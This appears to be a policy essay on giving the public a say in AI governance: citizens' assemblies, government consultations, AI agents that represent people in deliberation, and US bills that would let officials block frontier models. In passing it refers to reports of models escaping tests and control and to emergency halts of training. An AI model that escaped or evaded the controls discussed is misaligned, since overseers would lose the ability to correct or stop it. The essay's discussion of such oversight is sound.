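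The panel changed its members' opinions much more clearly than it changed policy. Members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Some may have lost fears that were based on misunderstandings. Others may have been responding to the demonstrations, or to several weekends with friendly people who work on AI. It is impossible to tell how much each of these mattered, because no second panel heard different speakers.

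### French-speaking Switzerland in 2025

The AI Center of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows how self-selection narrowed the pool of randomly chosen people. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing to give up four days, and then chose 40 of those volunteers.

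| | Survey respondents | Volunteers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Placed themselves at 8–10 on a left–right scale of 0–10 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The second lottery overcorrected the surplus of graduates but only partly restored the share of people on the political right. In a group this small, 8.1% is three people. The comparison starts with the survey respondents, so it leaves out the nine in ten people who never answered.

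Members spent the first weekend hearing from experts and two members of parliament, and sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the second weekend they reduced these to five and drafted proposals. Staff edited the final wording on a large screen while the members watched, which made it harder to change the meaning afterwards. The 20 proposals included a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit good practice.

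The assembly also proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL had organised the assembly, paid for part of it and supplied the main speaker. The recommendation would be more convincing if another organisation had run the assembly, although the members may well have reached this view without steering. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and 57% of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies.

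The proposals barely address catastrophic risk, although 63% of survey respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Slightly fewer, 59%, were as concerned about job losses. The members' introduction calls for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves, but none of the proposals sets out who should stop a dangerous model, or when. Switzerland has no leading frontier developer, so members may have thought they could achieve more on schools and jobs. Organisers who want to know how much catastrophic risk people would accept will probably have to ask them directly.

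As in Belgium, members viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start. That should worry campaigners who expect an informed public to vote for a halt, although neither group spent much time discussing extinction. The organisers offered the proposals as a basis for further debate, and no Swiss authority had promised to respond to them.

### Britain and Ireland

Pull The Plug's *About Us* asks the British government to fund the binding assemblies the group wants, and promises that the group will set one up itself if ministers prefer to listen to lobbyists. The group's *Let People Control AI* later invited people to a meeting on 5 December 2026 about the results of "the UK's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI".

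The House of the People, a project led by a grassroots group called Assemble, probably organised that assembly. The project's *The People's Charter* lists an "AI Sitting" as its second assembly, with its own charter and appeal for donations. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) reported that the second sitting would be held in Liverpool in February 2026. It was not a government project, so ministers were not obliged to respond to it.

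The House of the People first sat in July 2025. The stated purpose was to demand change in the face of wealth inequality, genocide and climate breakdown. Organisers had gathered ideas at 75 local meetings, and over three days 85 members turned these into almost 60 proposals, heard from experts and voted. More than 85% of members backed a list of priorities that included taxing wealth and cutting ties with Israel.

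Unlike the Belgian and Swiss lotteries, its lottery was open to anyone in the UK. The organisers then weighted the draw by age, region, gender, income, ethnicity and disability, according to the House of the People entry form. The form does not list political opinion. People who follow a campaign are more likely to hear about its lottery, so a group could match the census closely and still share the campaign's politics. Yaz Ashmawi, a facilitator, told Byline Times that assemblies offered an alternative to a "far-right path" for the country, which might reasonably deter conservatives who read it from applying.

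If the AI sitting used the same method, its results are better evidence of what interested volunteers concluded than of what the British public wants. Pull The Plug overstates the results by calling them a "democratic people's mandate".

The word "assembly" also covers events without a lottery. In October 2026, *City residents to have their say on AI and data centre boom* (Price, 2026) reported plans for a "people's assembly" in Cardiff where residents could discuss AI and data centres. Such meetings can reveal problems that officials have missed, but they can't show how common a view is.

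A permanent, publicly funded assembly would be easier to trust. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that recommends one to the British government. An Irish parliamentary committee has also called for a citizens' assembly on AI. Ireland has more reason than most countries to expect results. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended replacing the country's constitutional ban on most abortions. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and 66% of voters approved the change in 2018. In 2024, however, voters heavily rejected two amendments that grew out of a later assembly's work, after the government had changed the wording.

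### Landemore's plan to consult the world

An Irish assembly could influence Irish and European law, but it couldn't stop a training run in Texas. Some political theorists therefore want an assembly for the whole world. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, proposed using randomly chosen citizens to govern AI, and in August 2026 Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, offered a faster plan. She would prefer years of meetings in person, but fears that there isn't time. Her plan has three stages:

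1. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would combine the answers into a draft constitution and record where regions disagreed.
2. People would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries would hold assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global citizens' assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, could then approve, amend or replace the draft.

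If superintelligence arrived sooner than expected, the world would at least have the first draft.

The plan relies on the companies' reach. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users, and no government has ever been able to hold a conversation with so many people. But about a quarter of humanity is still offline, and none of these services is officially available in mainland China. Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. This precedent offers little reassurance if there may be only a few years to get AI right, because American women waited 131 years after the constitution took effect for a national right to vote.

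The models that combined the answers would also be biased. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries. It found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent. She suggests having several models debate the draft so that outsiders could see which positions the models had dropped, but a few companies would still control all the models.

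Belgium's panel provides a small test of AI summaries. Its organisers recorded some discussions and had a model summarise them, and the summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes, with a few details missing. Deciding which of a billion answers belong in a constitution is much harder than summarising one discussion, and no facilitator could check those decisions by hand.

The constitution would not be law either. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which campaigners and governments use to shame violators. She expects countries that refused to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. Somebody would have to impose those penalties, and the United States, which has the most influence over chips, might itself refuse to take part. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative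 Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can produce plenty of engagement without real influence unless an institution commits to using the results. Landemore asks Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to expand their earlier consultations, but those companies have never made such a commitment.

Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants governments to make citizens' deliberation a regular part of international talks on AI.

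### The race as a stag hunt

In September, Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed an assembly on a narrower and harder question, the pace of frontier AI. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They describe a race among American companies within a larger race between the United States and China. Companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules on the race among companies, so a slowdown between the two countries would also remove the companies' best excuse.

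Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people assume, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters who all keep to their posts will catch a stag and eat for days. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter goes after it only out of fear that someone else will.

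Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or to "pace", which means developing slowly enough to make each system safe. The numbers are only illustrative and show what the first developer gets.

| First developer's choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If the rival paces with probability p, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3, so pacing is the better choice only if p is at least 3/4. Both developers would rather pace together than race together, but a developer that is 70% sure its rival will pace should still race.

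More rivals make this harder. If one defector is enough to ruin the slowdown, a developer with five rivals needs to be at least 75% sure that all five will slow down. If each independently has a 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is only about 59%. Each would need a chance of about 94% to reach the 75% threshold.

Now suppose that racing while the other paces scores 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains a lasting lead. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because racing now scores higher than pacing whether the rival paces (5 against 4) or races (3 against 0). Being certain that the rival will pace no longer helps, since that is when racing scores highest. Only a change in the payoffs would help. For example, a treaty that took 2 points from a lone racer by cutting off its chips would reduce the 5 to 3 and restore the stag hunt.

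### Which game are companies and countries playing?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all agreed that AI development should slow down. People in a stag hunt would say this, but people in a prisoner's dilemma might too, since agreeing requires no sacrifice and may persuade a rival to slow down. The size of the prize is a better guide to which game the companies are playing. A company has little reason to race alone if it expects a short lead to bring a few months of extra sales, but a strong reason if it thinks the first developer to automate AI research will stay ahead permanently.

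The same applies to countries, where the case for a prisoner's dilemma is stronger. An American official has spoken of the need to win the race "absolutely". A government that sees AI as a decisive weapon will find a lead especially tempting, and it may also fear that a rival would use a lead against it.

Whether a developer does better to race depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is, and leaders may disagree about that. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if the winner keeps control of its AI and nothing if it doesn't, while pacing with a trusted rival is worth 4. Once the chance of losing control exceeds 20%, racing alone is worth less than 4, and the developer would do better to pace. Two governments could therefore see different incentives because one takes the danger more seriously. Good evidence of danger might slow the race more than any promise would.

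Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The second requirement matters as much as the first. A developer might think its rival is 60% likely to be pacing, and then hear from an evaluator that it is. If the evaluator would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 20% when it was false, the developer should be about 87% confident, which is enough to pace. But if the developer suspects that the evaluator would vouch for a racing rival 70% of the time, its confidence should rise only to about 66%, and it should race.

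An assembly could question the evaluators in public and demand to know who paid them, but it could not do the inspecting itself, because its members wouldn't know how to read the records of a training run. It could also define pacing. Without an agreed definition, a company might halve its largest training run, give the spare chips to AI agents that do research, and still claim to have slowed down. A definition written by people with no shares in any AI company would be harder to dismiss as a trick to help one company.

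This might work fairly well among companies in one country, especially if the law obliged them to give evidence. It is much less likely to reassure governments. In a global assembly of 150 people chosen in proportion to population, about 26 would be Chinese and six American. The White House could easily dismiss such a body, and might suspect that Beijing had pressured the Chinese members once it knew their names. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to each other's missile sites. An assembly would probably need similar inspections to support it, and governments that had them might not need the assembly for assurance. They would still need some way to decide what pace people want.

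### What an assembly should and should not decide

Assemblies are well suited to that question because it is about values. They are a poor way to work out why a model has escaped from a test, which requires specialists who can work quickly.

An assembly can contribute mainly before and after an emergency. Before OpenAI's September pause, for example, an assembly could have decided what kinds of incident should stop training, who had the authority to stop it and what they would have to show before restarting. Officials or company staff would then have acted within those limits.

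Afterwards, a new assembly could review whether they had done so. This may be the most neglected use of the method, and it is valuable because a company that investigates its own emergency has an interest in the result. The reviewers would need to guard against hindsight, since a halt that proved unnecessary may still have been right given the evidence at the time.

### Authority, cost and the choice of question

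Even a well-run assembly's authority is open to question, because voters did not choose its members and cannot remove them. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that the public would have to defer blindly to people whose reasons it had never considered. Her objection applies to Belgium's panel, whose members trusted AI far more by the end than at the start and so no longer resembled the Belgians they were supposed to represent.

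An assembly can avoid this problem by making recommendations that voters or their representatives then decide on, as Ireland's did on abortion. A binding assembly like the one Pull The Plug wants would need another source of authority, most plausibly a law that a parliament had passed and could repeal. Without such a law, 100 randomly chosen people have no more right than a company to decide what risks everyone else must bear.

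The objection about cost is weaker. Assemble's co-founder Molly May-Shelton told The Canary that the first sitting of the House of the People cost £80,000 (about £940 a member), and that most such assemblies cost more than £1 million. Much of the saving presumably came from using volunteers and an open lottery, which doesn't require letters to thousands of random addresses. Even the full price is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading AI system. The cost would add up if governments wanted an assembly for every new model, so they would do better to use assemblies for rules that apply to many models.

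Belgium paid members about €53 a day, which may not make up for the wages they lose over a weekend. Higher pay would probably do more to make a panel representative than another round of weighting would.

The choice of question may matter more than the deliberation itself. A ministry that promotes AI can ask how Europe should develop it, while a campaign against AI companies can ask how to take power from them. Members who dislike the question can complain, but they have only a few days and usually end up answering it. Since 2019, Belgium's German-speaking region has addressed this by having a permanent council of residents chosen by lottery pick the subjects. Other residents, also chosen by lottery, deliberate on them, and the regional parliament must give reasons if it rejects their recommendations. A similar council could put the building of superintelligence on the agenda even if neither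 ministers nor companies wanted to discuss it.

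## How governments take in public views

Few governments have held a citizens' assembly on AI. Many more have published a plan or a list of questions and invited anyone to comment, which is an older and cheaper method. A comment can change the law only if officials read it, accept it and persuade ministers or legislators to act on it.

### Three consultations on AI

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations by the United States, Colombia and Australia. All three governments published the comments they received, so it was possible to count the respondents.

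| Country | Subject | Time open | Responses | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Whether developers should be free to publish the weights of powerful models | Five weeks in 2024 | 326 | Individuals, 74% |
| Colombia | A national plan for adopting AI ethically | Nine days in 2024 | 73 | Academics, 58% |
| Australia | How to support responsible AI | Two months in 2023 | 510 | Individuals, 36% of the 447 published |

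That is about 19 responses per million residents in Australia, 1.4 in Colombia and one in the United States.

Colombia's science ministry released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the invitation, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry published the final version six days after the consultation closed, which was enough time to read the 73 responses but hardly enough to rethink a national plan. The final version had the same structure and content as the draft, although the ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and used them to refine the plan.

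The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. It publicised the consultation mainly through an official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks, so the people who replied were probably already following the debate. In July 2024 the agency advised against restricting open weights for now, much as the anonymous commenters had urged. But its report did not show how the comments had influenced it, so nobody can tell whether they persuaded officials or matched what officials already thought.

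Australia did much better. Officials held 11 roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. Their published response linked people's concerns to planned measures and answered particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. The government then appointed a temporary group of experts to help design "guardrails" for AI. In September 2024, it responded to demand for binding rules by proposing ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. In December 2025, it dropped that proposal and decided to rely mostly on existing laws.

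Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, which seems harsh on Australia's officials. They also criticise all three for drawing less than 1% of the population into the process. But 1% of Americans is more than three million people, and no agency could read that many comments properly. A few hundred comments from people with very different experiences would be more useful, and none of these governments tried hard enough to get them.

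### When officials have to answer

Only 32% of people across OECD countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation, according to a survey that Aaronson and Moreno cite. People have reason to doubt this when officials have no duty to reply.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires American agencies to invite comments before they make binding rules, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant objection. The NTIA was writing a report, so the law did not require it to invite comments or respond to objections. If Congress told an agency to set binding safety standards for frontier AI, a comment on the draft standards would normally carry more legal weight than any comment the NTIA received.

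Agencies may give some public comments more weight than others. In a 2006 study of rules made by four federal agencies, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses asked for, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. Companies can pay lawyers and engineers to find flaws in specific clauses. A parent who writes that she is frightened gives an agency much less to respond to, although she may be describing why the rule is needed.

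### Using AI to hear more people

AI could help people write more useful comments on AI policy. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds 3,653 versions of AI bills, laws and strategies, answers questions about them with citations, and lets people draft amendments. The researchers asked 24 people who knew little about two AI bills what they would change. Most wanted to know how the bills would work in practice, such as what they covered and who would enforce them. These are good questions to put to a legislator. But participants rarely opened the citations to check answers. In a separate test, the system found on average 83% of the relevant evidence, so a user who doesn't check could easily miss an important exception.

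AI also makes it easier to flood a consultation. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on internet regulation, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. Many of the fake comments were easy to spot because they repeated the same text, but a language model could write each one differently.

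A more ambitious proposal is to let AI agents take part in discussions on people's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a system that works in three steps:

1. An agent interviews a person about the subject.
2. The agent joins a written discussion with other people's agents. Each uses an alias and sends one message per round.
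3. After each round, a separate AI system drafts a policy, which it revises in response to the next round.

A person could be represented this way in far more discussions than they have time to attend. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes the kind of model such a system needs.

Researchers used a language model to write life stories for simulated people who, as a group, matched the make-up of the American population. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, these simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. A ministry that tested a draft law on simulated citizens might therefore find agreement that doesn't exist among real ones.

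To create disagreement, the researchers had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. They measured influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one a person wanted. The score was 100 minus half the sum of the differences. If someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chose 25 for each priority, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the score would be 80.

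In 5,947 of these discussions, again with simulated people, agents had more influence if they were told to write at length, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude, and less if they ran on a Mistral model. None of these factors depends on how good a person's reasons are. People who knew which instructions worked could gain influence at the expense of those who didn't, and whoever ran the system could favour someone by letting their agent speak last.

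In a study by Anthis and colleagues, 746 Americans tried three methods and rated their satisfaction with each out of ten. On average, they gave 7.6 to discussing a budget themselves with four AI agents, 6.9 to being represented by an agent, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Using a longer questionnaire, the researchers report that being represented by an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. On the ten-point scale, it closed about half the gap, since (6.9 − 6.1)/(7.6 − 6.1) ≈ 0.53.

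No participant discussed anything with another human, and the other agents all represented simulated people, so the experiment can't show whether real opponents would accept a policy their agents had negotiated. One participant felt their agent had been "steamrolled", and 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also discuss confidential information that a company or government can't show to the public. That might let people influence decisions about matters such as a secret security flaw, but they couldn't find out what their agent had heard or check whether it had argued well for them. The researchers recommend using agents to extend human participation, not to replace it.

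### Who could stop a dangerous model?

Better consultation would matter more if a public body could act on the results. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to let an agency block frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Representative Lori Trahan revised her FRONTIER Act in November, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Anthropic had also circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October.

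| Proposal | Who could stop a model, and how | Who would test it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department could block it, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve it before release. | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary could block it if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also have to meet government standards. | Government evaluators inside the companies |
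| Anthropic's draft | A federal court could block it if the Commerce Department asked and proved its case. | Evaluators who certify themselves |

The three congressional proposals would give the power to a department whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. Voters could hold somebody responsible for a bad decision, but only at the next election. The Politico report *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes another bill, from July, that would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, whose head also answers to the president.

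The proposals differ more in what happens if officials do nothing. If an evaluator warned that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen and the Commerce Secretary ignored the warning, the developer could still release the model under FRONTIER. It could probably do so under SAFE too, if the model met the published standards. The developer could not release the model under MONITOR because it would still need approval.

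The public would also find it hard to challenge official inaction in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sued the Food and Drug Administration for refusing to act against the drugs used in executions. The Supreme Court ruled that judges should generally not review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Courts can review a decision to approve something, but the person suing must show a concrete injury of their own, which is difficult when everyone shares the danger.

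MONITOR's licences would therefore give outsiders the most to work with, but also give the most power to a president who wanted to punish a company. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes a similar point about the delayed release of GPT-5.6. Congress could at least use a statute to require published criteria and written reasons, which the present arrangement lacks.

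SAFE is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of development. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. The centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

All of this depends on having enough skilled officials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses an earlier blueprint, says that a requirement for government assessment would bind developers only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

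### Anthropic's draft

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the company's proposal could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead.

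The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, so companies could choose whoever was easiest to satisfy. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on security, escaped models and automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

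Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. Officials had already made it restrict two of its models, and a company in that position might well fear that a president would use a blocking power to retaliate. But a law could address that concern without requiring the government to win in court before it blocks a release. For example, the secretary could halt a release for two weeks, and the halt would then lapse unless a court confirmed it. The court could weigh the dangers on both sides.

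### How critics changed a bill

The FRONTIER Act shows that outside criticism can change the text of a bill. It began in June 2026 as part of a 269-page draft by Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte. The draft's most disputed provision, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Obernolte said they had released the draft to hear from "stakeholders, experts, and the public", according to Roll Call.

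The lawyer Charlie Bullock replied in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that the draft bill contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. By the time the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, they had narrowed the override to state rules on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

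On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent the Senate a letter whose signatories included Consumer Reports and Common Cause. They asked for binding standards written by the government and for a federal minimum that states could exceed. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's November revision made federal law such a minimum, and neither MONITOR nor SAFE would override stronger state laws.

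The summer's incidents and the approaching election probably helped as much as the letters did. The change may also have lost the bill Obernolte's support, since he has not put his name to the revised version. The visible influence on it came from lawyers, think tanks and organised campaigns. Beyer is now inviting comments on SAFE from "experts and safety leaders", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The invitation does not mention the general public.

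### Lobbying and election money

A large company can write its own bill and hand it to legislators, while most people can only react to a bill that somebody else has written. Companies also press for changes to other people's drafts. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry objected to the June draft's audits, which came with fines of $1 million per violation. These fines are small compared with the cost of developing a leading system, so the audits may have worried companies more than the fines did.

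Supporters of regulation have interests too. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, welcomed the FRONTIER Act because he wanted "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Fathom had long promoted that idea. Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Competition could work better if the government licensed the auditors and assigned them to companies.

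Both sides also spend on elections. Leading the Future, a network backed by investors and AI executives, supports candidates who want lighter rules. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Hashim and colleagues report that spending in 2028 will probably far exceed what both sides spent on the midterms. The two camps may partly cancel each other out on how strict the law should be, but no comparable fund represents people who distrust all the companies.

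Money can influence legislators even when it doesn't change an election. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Some offices, chosen at random, learned that the people asking to meet were political donors. Senior officials were more than three times as likely to attend those meetings. A meeting gives people a chance to explain which clause of a bill they want changed, though it may not change how a legislator votes.

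### Britain's committees and ministers

In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and unelected peers, spent more than a year collecting views on AI and human rights. It received over 70 written submissions and questioned academics, campaigners, technology companies and regulators in ten public sessions. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The report focused mainly on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. The committee had stopped taking evidence before many of the year's most prominent AI incidents.

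The committee's recommendations therefore reflected witnesses' views fairly well, but a committee can't make ministers introduce a bill. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said soon afterwards that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, thought this overstated. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but the law does not forbid training as such.

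On Narayan's account, the person best placed to stop a dangerous model in Britain might be a photographer who sues for copyright infringement with the help of a good lawyer. The photographer could do nothing about a developer that had paid for its data, and would probably struggle against one that had trained its model abroad, as the leading American companies generally do.

On 18 November a House of Commons committee published another report, *Guardrails for growth*. The government normally has two months to respond, and it can do so by explaining why it disagrees. Burnham has indicated that he wants international principles before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter.

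### Do elected legislatures already give the public a say?

Johannes Himmelreich and others who would rather improve existing institutions than add new ones can make a strong case for legislatures. Voters choose legislators and can remove them, but they can't do either with METR's evaluators or the members of a citizens' assembly. Legislatures can also compel cooperation. METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions, but a congressional committee can subpoena documents and question executives under oath. Jensen Huang of Nvidia faced hostile questioning in both chambers in early December over the diversion of chips to China, and Hashim and colleagues think subpoenas for Nvidia's directors are likely.

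California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California is now considering emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

Congress has been much slower. The Senate was on its summer break until 14 September while reports of escaped models accumulated (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senator Schiff wondered "whether Congress is asleep at the wheel" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

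The FRONTIER Act went from draft to formal bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. Enacting a bill is harder than introducing one, because any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. SAFE would allow emergency halts almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, so if it became law in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might be building its own successors without human help before then, during 2027.

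Legislatures may also listen to some people much more than others. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with federal policy on 1,779 questions. They found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on whether a policy changed, after accounting for the preferences of rich people and organised interest groups. Critics reply that rich and average Americans agree on most questions, so ordinary people often get what they want anyway. That is less reassuring for AI safety, because most voters favour stricter rules and some of the world's richest companies would have to follow them.

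Legislatures have so far given the public only a limited say in AI safety. Voters in three states have some say through laws that require developers to disclose their risks. Congress has the authority to give Americans much more, but it has not yet decided whether to use it.

People outside the United States can't vote for Congress. Burnham's answer is the "Manchester Compact", an agreement that Britain will seek in 2027 as chair of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and India. According to the prime minister's office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It could give Indian or Brazilian voters indirect influence, through their governments, over systems built in California. But the G20 works by consensus, so the American government could keep out anything it disliked. It could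 also sign and do nothing, because G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and people in other countries would still depend on American officials to stop a dangerous American model.
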